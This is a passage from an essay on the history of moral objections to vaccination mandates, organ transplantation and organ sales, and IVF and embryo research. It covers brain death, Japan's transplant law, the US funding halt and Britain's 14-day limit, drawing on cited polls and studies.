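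The health department then tried to end some of the school vaccine mandates without the legislature. Florida's statute lists some required vaccines, including those for measles and polio, and the department can add or remove others by rule. In August it proposed dropping four: hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis. The first draft also extended the religious exemption to moral and ethical beliefs, but the department had removed that clause by October, as Sexton (2026) reported in *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration's proposed vax rule*. Opponents challenged the rule before an administrative judge, and by 23 October the department had halted it, according to Pedersen (2026) in *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*.

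Meanwhile, more parents have used the exemptions already available to them. The August 2026 update of *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the exemption rate at 4.2 per cent in 2025–26, up from 3.6 per cent a year earlier. That is about 155,000 children, some of whom are missing only one vaccine. Non-medical exemptions have risen from 1.9 per cent in 2020–21 to 4.0 per cent, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026).

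State figures suggest that the law still affects behaviour. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine ranges from 98.9 per cent of kindergartners in West Virginia to 75.2 per cent in Idaho. In Idaho 17 per cent have a non-medical exemption. The difference may not be due to the law alone, because voters who distrust vaccines also tend to elect legislators who make exemptions easy. But it is hard to explain the jump in English exemption certificates after 1907 that way, because it happened in one country within a year or so.

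### Did the objection ever fade?

The arguments of the 1720s faded. Childs does not argue that God sends measles and that doctors have no right to prevent it, and nobody now fears that vaccination will make a child grow horns. The cell-line objection could not have existed before the 1960s. The Victorian complaint that the state has no business deciding what goes into a child's body has returned most directly. People once raised it against smallpox vaccination and now raise it against other vaccines; the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

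People may accept vaccination without dropping their objections to it, as many residents of Gloucester evidently did when they feared smallpox for a few months in 1896. By then about 85 per cent of the city's children were unvaccinated, and a smallpox epidemic that year killed 434 people. Doctors then carried out nearly 35,000 vaccinations in two months, in a city of 42,000. At the next election anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the city council and on the board that enforced the law. By the 1920s more than 80 per cent of the city's infants were again going unvaccinated.

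A similar swing may be under way in the United States, where measles has returned and which lost its measles-elimination status in November 2026. Maine's legislature ended the state's religious exemption because vaccination rates had fallen too low, and 71 per cent of voters upheld the change in a referendum. Exemptions can therefore narrow as well as widen, depending partly on how much disease people see around them.

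The revival is a reason to doubt that moral objections disappear once a technology has proved useful. Two centuries of use did not end the objection to vaccination, which is stronger now than it was in 2020 but has still not led to a ban. The nearest recent attempt was a Montana bill to ban messenger RNA vaccines, the type used in the main Covid-19 shots. The state House voted it down in 2025. Florida's plan would have left all four vaccines available to any family that wanted them.

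## Organ transplantation: donation accepted, sale still banned

Parents who refused vaccination were objecting to something done to their own children, whereas transplantation requires a surgeon to take an organ from one person to treat another. Critics said that surgeons were mutilating healthy donors and violating corpses, and later that they were killing patients to get their hearts. Most countries now allow people to donate organs, in life or after death, but almost every country still makes it a crime to sell one.

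### Taking a kidney from a healthy person

On 23 December 1954 the surgeon Joseph Murray and his colleagues in Boston took a kidney from Ronald Herrick, a healthy man of 23, and put it into his identical twin Richard, whose kidneys were failing. The immune system normally attacks an organ from another person, a reaction called rejection, but Richard's body accepted his twin's kidney and he lived eight more years. *Living Organ Donation*, a review of the ethics of these operations, dates the first successful kidney transplant to 1954.

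The operation could not benefit Ronald Herrick medically. Surgeons trained to do no harm disliked cutting into a healthy person. Catholic doctors also had to consider the Church's principle of totality, which allows a surgeon to remove part of a body only for the good of that same body, as when he amputates a gangrenous leg. Some theologians tried to stretch the principle by arguing that each person belongs to humanity as an organ belongs to a body. Pope Pius XII rejected this argument in May 1956. It would also have justified a state taking people's organs without their consent.

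Gerald Kelly, an American Jesuit, offered a narrower defence that kept the rule against mutilation but allowed the operation. He distinguished anatomical integrity, which a donor loses along with the kidney, from functional integrity, which the donor keeps because one healthy kidney can do the work of two. Charity could justify giving up a spare organ but not a vital function, so a living person could give one kidney, but never both kidneys or a heart.

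In 1957 Massachusetts judges let surgeons transplant kidneys from healthy boys too young to consent to their twin brothers. The judges reasoned that each donor would also benefit, because he would suffer grave emotional harm if his brother died. This argument does not extend to donations between strangers, and many surgeons remained suspicious of donors who were not relatives.

### Taking organs from the dead

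People objected to cutting up corpses long before anyone could transplant an organ. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) describes the shortage of bodies for anatomy classes in Britain in the 1820s, when the law let anatomists dissect only executed murderers. Anatomists got most of their bodies from "resurrection men", who robbed graves. Parliament overrode the objection with the Anatomy Act of 1832, which widened the legal supply largely by giving anatomists the unclaimed bodies of people who had died in workhouses. The change therefore fell mainly on the poor.

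Organ donation gained acceptance by relying on consent. Pius XII said in a 1956 address that a corpse deserves respect but no longer has rights, so doctors could take its corneas to restore someone's sight. He did not consider every payment for a cornea immoral, though he thought it more admirable to refuse one. In the United States, a 1968 model law let adults agree in advance to donate their organs after death, and every state adopted it within a few years. Anyone who believed that a body should be buried whole could decline.

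### When is a donor dead?

A transplanted heart must come from someone who has just died, and doctors had always taken a stopped heart as a sign of death. By the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after injury had destroyed the brain. In November 1957 Pius XII told anaesthetists that the moment of death was for doctors, not the Church, to define. He added that they need not continue extraordinary treatment once it was hopeless.

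Heart surgeons at first avoided the question by waiting for the donor's heart to stop. Stolf's *History of Heart Transplantation* (2017) recounts that James Hardy's team in Mississippi decided to do this in 1964, knowing that a donor's heart would rarely stop just when a patient needed it. When a patient collapsed and they had no human heart, they used a chimpanzee's, and the patient died an hour later. On 3 December 1967, Christiaan Barnard performed the first transplant of a human heart, in Cape Town. The donor was Denise Darvall, who had been hit by a drunk driver. Barnard's team turned off her ventilator, waited for her heart to stop and then revived it with a heart-lung machine.

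In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed treating the permanent loss of all brain function as death, even if the heart was still beating. Doctors would check that the patient had no reflexes, did not respond to intense pain, and did not move or breathe, even when taken off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would support the diagnosis. Doctors would repeat the tests after 24 hours and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can make a living brain appear dead. To limit conflicts of interest, the doctors who declared death were to have no part in the transplant.

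The committee justified the change by saying that hopeless patients were a burden on families and hospitals, and that the old definition could cause controversy over obtaining organs. Neither reason shows that these patients are dead. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody knows exactly where life ends, so doctors should treat a patient as alive when in doubt.

Later defenders of the brain-death standard had a better argument: the brain makes the organs work together as one organism, so without it a ventilated body is only a collection of living parts. In 1998 the American neurologist Alan Shewmon published cases that count against this, including a boy whose body had survived for more than fourteen years after the diagnosis, growing and fighting off infections. A defender can reply that someone who will never again be conscious or breathe unaided is dead anyway, but no test can settle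 that, because it is a judgement about what makes a human life.

The law accepted brain death while philosophers still disagreed about it. In May 1968 surgeons in Richmond, Virginia, took the heart of Bruce Tucker, a labourer with a severe head injury, without his family's knowledge. Tucker's brother sued the surgeons but lost before a jury in 1972. Most US states adopted a 1981 model statute that made the irreversible loss of all brain function a legal form of death. Pope John Paul II accepted the criterion in 2000. But New Jersey bars doctors from declaring death by this criterion if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs.

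### The rush to transplant hearts, and the halt

Barnard's first heart transplant patient died after 18 days. His second, Philip Blaiberg, left hospital and lived for 19 months, while most other early attempts failed. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* credits Blaiberg's survival, more than any other factor, with the guarded optimism that followed.

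By the end of 1968, surgeons at 52 centres in 17 countries had carried out 102 heart transplants, according to Stolf. They did 50 more in 1969, fewer than 20 in 1970 and 10 in 1971. The number fell because few patients survived for long. Of the hundred or so patients in the first year, only 40 lived past the ninth day, according to Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*. The cardiologist James Young recalled on MDedge that a magazine had listed the first 102 transplants, and that perhaps two or three of those patients were still alive. Stanford University's surgeons, who had practised on dogs for years, had much better results. Of their first 20 patients, 42 per cent lived for six months and 35 per cent for a year.

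In 1970 the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium on heart transplants, and most major centres stopped performing them, though no law required it. The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey called this kind of pause a "clinical moratorium", in which doctors suspend an experimental treatment because too many patients are dying and colleagues, patients or the press want them to stop.

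Fox and Swazey developed the idea of a clinical moratorium from surgery on the heart's mitral valve, which surgeons tried in the 1920s, gave up as too dangerous and resumed in the 1940s. They applied it to heart transplants in *The courage to fail* (1974). Doctors who join a clinical moratorium usually expect to resume the treatment when the results improve, and have not concluded that it is wrong. Early failures are common. *Assessing the Artificial Heart* (Swazey, Watkins and Fox, 1986) compared the poor first results of artificial hearts with those of many other treatments first tried on desperately ill people.

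Four heart transplant programmes continued through the 1970s, in Cape Town, Stanford, Richmond and Paris. At Stanford, Philip Caves introduced the bioptome, a forceps passed through a vein to take a tiny sample of heart muscle, which let doctors detect rejection before the heart failed. The other big advance was cyclosporine, a drug from a soil fungus. It blocks the T cells that lead the attack on foreign tissue and has fewer side effects than the older drugs. Doctors gave it to kidney patients in 1978, and Stanford began using it for hearts in 1980. Masarone and colleagues report that one-year survival rose from below 50 per cent to above 80 per cent, and that surgeons now transplant more than 5,000 hearts a year.

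Cyclosporine does not explain the whole recovery. Britain had stopped heart transplants after several failures in 1968, and Terence English performed the country's first successful one in July 1979, before Stanford first gave the drug to a heart patient. According to *Follow Your Heart*, his patient lived for more than five years. But the number of centres grew rapidly only after 1980.

Moral doubts about brain death probably did little to cause the halt. Surgeons said they stopped because of the death rate, and they resumed when it fell, although the arguments about the definition of death had not changed. In Japan, however, the definition of death was the main obstacle, and better drugs did not remove it.

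### Thirty years without a heart transplant in Japan

On 8 August 1968, three days after the Harvard report appeared, Juro Wada of Sapporo Medical College transplanted the heart of a young man who had nearly drowned into an eighteen-year-old patient, who lived for another 83 days. Critics then questioned whether the patient had needed a new heart and whether the donor's brain death had been properly confirmed, according to *Challenges in advanced heart failure care in Japan*. Wada was accused of murder. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* reports that he was arrested and later acquitted, but the more common account is that prosecutors dropped the case in 1970 without a trial.

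Japanese law neither forbade taking organs from brain-dead patients nor protected surgeons who did it. Doctors still transplanted kidneys, and a 1957 law let families consent to cornea removal. Japan's electroencephalography society published standards for diagnosing brain death in 1974, and the government approved a donor card in 1977 without saying when a donor counted as dead, according to *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*.

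Japan's parliament passed the Organ Transplant Act in 1997, after a decade of national debate. As *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death* explains, the Act recognised brain death only in patients who had agreed to donate and whose families did not refuse. Everyone else was legally alive until their heart stopped. One patient could therefore be legally dead and another in the same condition alive, depending on what they had signed. This is hard to defend as an account of death, but it let people who rejected brain death keep the older definition. The first lawful donation from a brain-dead donor followed in February 1999.

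Few people had signed the necessary declaration, and Japan had only 86 brain-dead donors before the law changed again in July 2010. The two main changes, described in *Organ donation after extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, let families consent if the patient's wishes were unknown and allowed children under 15 to become donors. By the end of 2024 the total had reached 1,064, according to *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan*. The average rose from about eight donors a year to almost seventy. In 843 cases the family alone gave consent, which the 1997 rules would not have allowed.

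Donation is still rare in Japan. In 2025 Japanese hospitals identified 6,466 patients who might have met the criteria for brain death, and 144 people became donors (日本時事新聞, *脳死とされうる6466人、臓器提供は144人 厚労省委員会が11日に提供体制を審議*, 2026). That is slightly more than one donor per million people. Spain, the world leader, had 53.2 per million in the same year, though its figure includes many donors whose hearts had already stopped (Público, *España revalida su liderazgo mundial en donación de órganos*, 2026). In January 2024, 861 people in Japan were waiting for a heart, the average wait was more than four years, and the queue was not improving (Kotani, *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan*, 2025). A health ministry committee spent the second half of 2026 discussing how to increase donation.

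The Wada scandal and problems with hospitals probably explain more of Japan's delay and low donation rate than culture does, although many writers attribute the delay to culture. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* points to Confucian respect for the family, whose consent doctors still need before they can declare brain death. But Taiwan and South Korea, which also have strong Confucian traditions, legalised donation after brain death in 1987 and 2000 and have several times Japan's donation rate. Only certain types of Japanese hospital may handle these donations, and some of those have no adequate system for them. The tenfold rise after 2010 also suggests that the consent rule caused much of the earlier shortage, because Japanese culture can hardly have changed that much in a few years.

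### The ban on selling organs

People came to accept organ donation partly because the organs were gifts. In 1983 Barry Jacobs, a Virginia doctor, announced a plan to buy kidneys from healthy people, many of them poor, and sell the kidneys to patients. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which makes it a crime to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", punishable by up to five years in prison.

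Other countries and international bodies took the same position. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed guiding principles in 1991, and a revised version in 2010, which say that people should donate organs without payment. A 2002 Council of Europe protocol forbids financial gain from the human body and its parts. These rules allow donors to recover expenses and lost earnings. Iran is the only country where donors can legally be paid (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, *Paying for Kidneys?*, 2019). Since 1988 its government has paid living donors a fixed sum, and the patient usually adds more.

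The US ban has lasted 42 years, and prosecutors obtained the first conviction under it only in 2011. It is less clear that people largely obey the rule worldwide. A 2007 estimate in the WHO's *Bulletin* put the organ trade at 5 to 10 per cent of all kidney transplants. In the model presented in *Forbidden Transactions and Black Markets*, even mild penalties can eliminate an illegal trade if enough people disapprove of it and are willing to punish it. If too few do, the trade becomes much harder to stop as it grows.

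The economist Alvin Roth uses the word repugnance for outsiders' disapproval of a deal between willing parties. One of his examples is a 1998 referendum in which Californians voted by 60 to 40 per cent to ban restaurants from serving horsemeat. The voters could already avoid eating horses, but they wanted to stop others from doing so. Money often makes an acceptable act repugnant. People admire someone who gives a kidney to a friend but condemn selling one.

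Kidney exchange shows how much the objection to trading organs depends on money. Suppose a woman wants to give her husband a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and another couple has the same problem. If each donor's kidney suits the other donor's spouse, the couples can swap. Each donor gives up a kidney to obtain one for their spouse, which looks much like a trade. In 2007 Congress confirmed that the 1984 Act did not forbid such swaps, and the House approved the change by 422 to 0.

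### Arguments for and against the ban

Opponents of payment argue that it treats the body as an object. John Paul II, who had praised organ donation, told transplant surgeons in 2000 that any trade in organs violated the dignity of the person. That is a moral-boundary objection, and making the operation safer would not answer it. Economists reply that poor people already take dangerous jobs for wages without losing their dignity. Roth, who is sympathetic to new ways of increasing transplants, points out that most such replies would also justify letting a living person sell an eye, an arm or a heart.

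Not every religious tradition shares the objection. According to Roth, many Jewish authorities hold that a living donor may accept payment in some circumstances, because saving a life is so important. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach thought that someone who sold a kidney intending to save a life did a good deed, but that if poverty drove anyone to sell, the community should examine its conscience.

Strong evidence supports the exploitation argument. In 2001 Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people in Chennai, India, who had sold a kidney, almost all of them to pay debts. Their family income had fallen by a third on average since the sale, most were still in debt, and 86 per cent said their health had worsened. Seventy-nine per cent would advise someone in their position against selling.

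Chennai's trade, however, was illegal or barely regulated, and a public agency that paid well and provided lifelong medical care might produce better results. Supporters of payment add that a ban does not make anyone less poor. Janet Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the repugnance felt by "the rich and healthy" could not justify taking away "the only hope of the destitute and dying". This argument holds only if selling leaves people better off, which it did not do for the Chennai sellers.

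Even a generous scheme could put pressure on poor people to donate. When American transplant specialists proposed in 2006 to give living donors insurance, lost wages and $5,000 for pain and suffering, a critic answered that for someone on the minimum wage this might be several months' pay. Two Iranian doctors argue, by contrast, that the availability of paid strangers in Iran has reduced the pressure on patients' relatives to donate.

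Another objection is that payment would discourage unpaid donation. If kidneys could be bought, relatives might stop volunteering theirs and families might refuse to donate the organs of the dead, which would also reduce the supply of hearts and livers. This is a risk objection, since a trial could test it, but the 1984 Act blocks such a trial in the United States. Critics of the ban find this circular, but its defenders can answer that a trial would itself commit the wrong they object to, and that lost goodwill might not return afterward.

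Slippery-slope predictions have a mixed record. Some doctors once feared that accepting kidneys from unrelated living donors would lead to abuse, but such donors are now common. Roth also reports an informal poll of American transplant surgeons, taken after a debate on compensation in early 2007, in which a majority said they would consider a trial of it.

### What the public thinks about paying donors

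Elias and colleagues surveyed 2,666 American adults online in late 2017. Each person read about the kidney shortage and then considered one of eight systems for paying donors, assigned at random. The systems varied in whether donors received cash or benefits such as tax credits, whether the amount was $30,000 or $100,000, and whether a public agency or the patient paid. Participants then chose between that system and current law for each of five possible increases in the number of transplants.

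Across the eight systems, an average of 57 per cent of participants favoured payment even if it produced no extra transplants. About 70 per cent favoured it if every patient who needed a kidney would get one. The amount and form of payment did not affect support, but support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid, mainly because participants thought it unfair for the rich to get kidneys first.

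Participants fell into three main groups. About 46 per cent supported payment at every level, 21 per cent opposed it at every level, and 18 per cent switched to supporting it if enough lives were at stake. The firm opponents seem to have a moral-boundary objection, although someone who expected sellers to suffer might also be unmoved by extra transplants. Most firm opponents also acted on their view. Participants could earn money by letting the researchers donate to a foundation that supports compensation for donors, and only 21 per cent of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 43 per cent of the others.

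The long introduction about the shortage may have raised support, and survey respondents have not heard a campaign against the proposal. Even so, a majority favoured something that has been a federal crime for decades.

Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, found a similar mismatch between opinion and law for other transactions involving the body. They surveyed roughly 500 people in each of Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States, but did not ask about selling kidneys. Participants read about a paid surrogate mother, a prostitute, and a Filipino couple who could not afford a transplant and exchanged kidneys with a couple in a rich country, whose insurer paid for both operations.

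At least three-quarters of participants in every country wanted the kidney exchange to be legal, including Germany, where the law essentially forbids it. Majorities in all four countries also supported surrogacy, which Germany and Spain prohibit. Prostitution had majority support only in Germany. Opponents of the exchange did not feel more strongly than its supporters. Younger people were no more favourable than older ones, so the laws are unlikely to simply reflect an earlier majority. Roth and Wang suspect that professional or religious groups influence legislation on subjects that most voters seldom think about.

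The survey's design probably raised support for kidney exchange a little, because every respondent read about it last, directly after prostitution. Law and opinion were also somewhat related, since support for each transaction was higher where it was already legal. Professional groups have plausibly helped keep organ sales banned, as the main transplant societies in the United States and Europe have opposed payment for decades. Organisations strongly opposed to a change can easily prevail over a majority that mildly favours it.

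Roth also concluded in 2007 that repugnance can last a very long time, but that institutions can change quickly once it fades. He has continued to argue for regulation over prohibition. In a Stanford account of his views (2026), he argues that black markets persist because buyers and sellers do not see themselves as victims, and that a ban leaves them without safeguards.

American reformers have tried to narrow the ban rather than repeal it. About 95,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney in 2018, and around 90,000 were waiting in 2024. In 2022 Representatives Matt Cartwright, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, sponsored a bill to permit government-run pilot studies of incentives for donors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a way to collect evidence on benefits and unintended harms, but Congress did not pass it. The End Kidney Deaths Act,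 which members of both parties introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would give a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger. The public would pay instead of the patient, which avoids the feature that participants in the 2017 survey disliked most.

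## IVF: from condemnation to routine medicine

The doctors who developed IVF could not argue that they were saving a life, as surgeons who took kidneys from healthy donors could, because infertility does not kill. They were also putting at risk a person who did not yet exist. Churches, scientists and politicians condemned the technique, which has since produced more than ten million children.

In a typical treatment, a woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, and laboratory staff fertilise them with sperm. The embryos grow for a few days before the doctor transfers one or more to the womb, and the clinic can freeze the rest. Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, worked on IVF for a decade before Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise on 25 July 1978. By early 1979 the two men had reported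 32 embryo transfers, four pregnancies and two healthy babies.

### The case against the test-tube baby

Pope Pius XII condemned attempts to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory in 1956, long before anyone had achieved a pregnancy that way. Three days after Louise Brown's birth, Thomas Kelly, an official of the US Catholic bishops, said that the power to alter conception did not give science the moral right to do so. The usual reply was that most of medicine alters nature, so an objector has to explain why conception is different.

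*Donum Vitae*, an instruction issued by the Vatican's doctrinal office in February 1987, argued that sex between spouses both expresses their love and can create life, and that people must not deliberately separate the two. In its view, IVF separates them by allowing procreation without sex, just as contraception does by allowing sex without procreation. It held that a child should come from the parents' gift of themselves to each other, not from a technician's work, so IVF would be wrong even if a married couple used their own egg and sperm and no embryo died. The office accepted treatments that help intercourse lead to conception, and it insisted that parents and society welcome any child born through IVF. It repeated this teaching in 2008.

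The argument is consistent, but it depends on a premise that many Catholics reject whenever they use contraception. Parents who went through years of treatment hardly regard their child as a manufactured object. The Vatican can reply that it is judging the act, not the parents' feelings, but that will persuade only people who already accept its account of what sex is for.

Other critics worried about harm to the child. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey argued in 1972 that nobody could consent, on behalf of a child not yet conceived, to the risk of being born damaged. Although this objection concerned risk, evidence could not have answered it in advance, because showing that IVF produced healthy children required the experiment Ramsey thought forbidden. Britain's Medical Research Council took a more ordinary view of the risk, and refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe in 1971 partly because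 it wanted more studies in monkeys first. The two men continued with private money.

Most IVF children have turned out healthy. They have somewhat higher rates of premature birth and birth defects than other children, which partly reflect twin pregnancies and their parents' infertility. These results would reassure anyone worried only about safety, but they do not refute Ramsey, since taking the risk may have been wrong even though it turned out well.

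The most durable objection to IVF has been about the embryos that die. In 1978 and 1979 the US government's Ethics Advisory Board heard from 179 people at eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters. Its report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), records that opponents of federal funding most often appealed to the moral status of the embryo. Some of these opponents wanted to protect embryos, and said they might accept IVF if doctors fertilised only one egg at a time or froze the spare embryos for later use. Others had asked for the same rule but would still have objected under those conditions, because they thought it immoral to interfere with natural reproduction.

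Supporters pointed out that many embryos die in ordinary reproduction. The board cited an estimate that only 37 per cent of fertilised eggs survive to birth. This is a poor justification for destroying embryos, because everyone dies naturally and that does not excuse killing. It is a better argument against the opponents' premise that an embryo is a person. If that were true, natural embryo loss would be the worst public health disaster in the world, and very few people treat it as one.

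The board concluded that an embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. This was a middle position between the view that an embryo deserves the same protection as a child and the view that it is no different from other living cells.

Many critics also predicted where IVF would lead. *From Yuck to Yippee*, a column in the American libertarian magazine Reason, recalls a 1972 article in which the bioethicist Willard Gaylin warned of embryo selection, donated eggs, paid surrogate mothers and cloned people. Everything on his list except cloning has happened. The column presents this as reassuring because people came to accept each step. Someone who thinks paid surrogacy is wrong could read the same history as proof that Gaylin was right to worry.

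### Public opinion before and after July 1978

According to the same column, most Americans told Harris pollsters in 1969 that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The column doesn't give the exact percentage or the wording of the question.

Gallup telephoned 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 93 per cent had heard about the baby. Sixty per cent favoured IVF and 28 per cent opposed it. Fifty-three per cent said they would use it if they wanted a child and could not have one otherwise.

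These two polls cannot show that one healthy baby changed public opinion. They were nine years apart and used different questions, and attitudes to sex and contraception changed a great deal in between. The wording of Gallup's question also favoured IVF. Respondents could support the procedure because it would help childless couples, or oppose it because it was "not natural", and the question did not mention any risk to the child.

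A Harris survey of 1,501 American women for *Parents* magazine that month did ask about risk, and found much more caution. While 85 per cent said that IVF should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children, 63 per cent wanted it barred as standard practice until research had shown whether it made birth defects more likely, and only 24 per cent wanted it available at once. Half of the women surveyed opposed federal funding for IVF research, so at least 13 per cent must have wanted the research done first but not paid for by the federal government.

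Public support for IVF increased as children conceived through it grew up. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that approval of IVF for infertile married couples in Australia rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. In the United States, a 2013 Pew survey found that 12 per cent of respondents thought using IVF was morally wrong and 46 per cent did not consider it a moral issue. The Conversation compares the 12 per cent with the 28 per cent who opposed IVF in 1978, although the questions differed.

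Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported that in May 2024, 82 per cent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent called it wrong. But only 49 per cent thought it moral to destroy frozen embryos left over from treatment, and 43 per cent did not. At least a quarter of Americans therefore accept IVF while objecting to something clinics routinely do.

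The newest survey is Ipsos' *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing*, which the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports embryo research, published in July 2026. Majorities in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy thought the state should definitely or probably pay for infertile people's treatment.

### How the United States stopped paying for research

The US government never banned IVF, but for almost two decades it did not fund IVF research. Time's 1979 article *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reports that new grants were barred from August 1975 and that American experiments had almost stopped for lack of money. Federal rules allowed grants only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal, and no such board was operating for the first two years.

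The board's first IVF application arrived in 1977, from Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University, who wanted to check whether laboratory fertilisation damaged an embryo's chromosomes. After Louise Brown's birth, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, also asked the board to consider IVF in general. Its thirteen members included doctors, a Jesuit theologian and the philosopher Sissela Bok.

In May 1979 the US Ethics Advisory Board reported that IVF research was "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", by which it meant that the research was defensible but still open to legitimate dispute. Researchers would have to study mainly the safety and effectiveness of IVF, get informed consent from the people who gave eggs and sperm, and stop growing any embryo at 14 days. They could transfer an embryo only to a married woman, and only if it came from her eggs and her husband's sperm. The board did not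 say whether the government should fund the research.

Califano never accepted the recommendations, and neither did his successors. In 1980 the government diverted the board's budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics, and the board closed. According to the Guttmacher Institute, it had not approved a single IVF application. The rule requiring its approval for federal funding was still in force, so the government funded no IVF research, and nobody had to vote for this outcome or defend it.

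The halt nearly ended in 1989, when a later health secretary, Otis Bowen, decided to set up a new board but left office just before signing its charter. Most writers call the halt a de facto moratorium. Cook-Deegan argues that "it was a ban", because the government kept a rule after making its condition impossible to meet.

The rule applied only to federal money. In 1980 Howard and Georgeanna Jones opened an IVF clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, despite protests from anti-abortion groups, and in December 1981 one of their patients gave birth to the first American IVF baby. By the end of the decade more than a hundred US clinics offered the treatment, and patients' fees paid for much of the research. In 1988 Congress's technology assessment office concluded that the halt in federal funding had deprived the government of its most direct means of preventing bad practice. The Ethics Advisory Board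 had foreseen this problem, arguing that federal involvement could help resolve questions of risk and discourage abuse.

Congress removed the review requirement in 1993. Researchers soon began applying for grants, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was reluctant to fund them without guidelines, as BioWorld reported at the time. The NIH set up a panel, which in 1994 recommended funding some embryo research, including work on embryos created for research. On 2 December, President Clinton rejected the proposal to fund work on such embryos, within hours of the NIH advisory committee endorsing it.

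Early in 1996, a newly Republican Congress attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to NIH's budget. The amendment bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them or exposes them to more than a small risk. In that year's debates, supporters invoked Nazi atrocities and opponents invoked the Flat Earth Society. An attempt to remove the amendment failed in July 1996, and Congress has renewed it ever since.

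Opponents of embryo research see this history differently. A former spokesman for the US Catholic bishops, writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, complains that the expert panels started from moral premises at odds with those of the governments they advised. His criticism of the method has some merit, because the choice of members strongly influences an ethics panel's conclusions. But choosing sympathetic members did not guarantee that their advice would be followed, since the president overruled the 1994 panel even though he had appointed its sponsors.

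Under the funding bar, a federally funded scientist may not study an embryo that a clinic is free to throw away. The rule makes more sense as a protection for taxpayers than for embryos, because people who regard embryo research as killing do not have to pay for it. Like the English conscience clause on vaccination, it has lasted because it spares objectors from taking part while leaving patients free to get the treatment they want.

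### Britain and the fourteen-day limit

In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and embryo research. The committee's 1984 report accepted IVF and proposed a licensing authority to oversee clinics and laboratories. It also recommended a criminal ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Three of the sixteen members opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed making embryos for research.

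The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form, appears at about 14 days. Until then an embryo can split into twins, and some philosophers inferred that no individual human being exists before that point. Critics answered that an embryo able to split can still be one individual until it does. Warnock gave a more practical defence, that a workable law needed a fixed number. Her committee had not picked 14 at random, but a slightly different number would also have worked, according to her remarks in BioEdge (2026).

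Parliament at first seemed likely to reject the compromise. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, that would have outlawed embryo research and required the health secretary's permission for each IVF treatment. The bill ran out of time that June, after the Labour MP Dennis Skinner used up the hours its supporters needed by moving a motion about a by-election.

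Scientists and patients used the delay to organise. They founded a campaign group, Progress, which argued that embryo research could prevent miscarriages and inherited diseases. In April 1990 a team at London's Hammersmith Hospital announced the pregnancies of women whose embryos it had tested so that they could avoid having sons with a serious genetic disease. Days later the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. More than 250 extra MPs took part than in the earlier vote, so the totals don't show exactly how many MPs changed their minds. But supporters of research had gained about 300 votes and opponents had lost 45, so the campaign probably mattered.

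The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put Warnock's scheme into law, and the licensing authority it created still regulates British clinics. Parliament later extended the same framework to research cloning and mitochondrial donation, voting separately on each.

The 14-day limit is a lasting ban by the usual measures, since it has been in force for 35 years and scientists have obeyed it. For most of that time, however, they could not have broken it. Nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The philosopher Anna Smajdor, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, suggests that the limit may never have been a moral constraint, only a signal to the public that some things were off limits.

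Pressure to extend the 14-day limit on human embryo research began once scientists could keep embryos alive that long. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition on growing embryos past 14 days. Britain's regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended 30 days.

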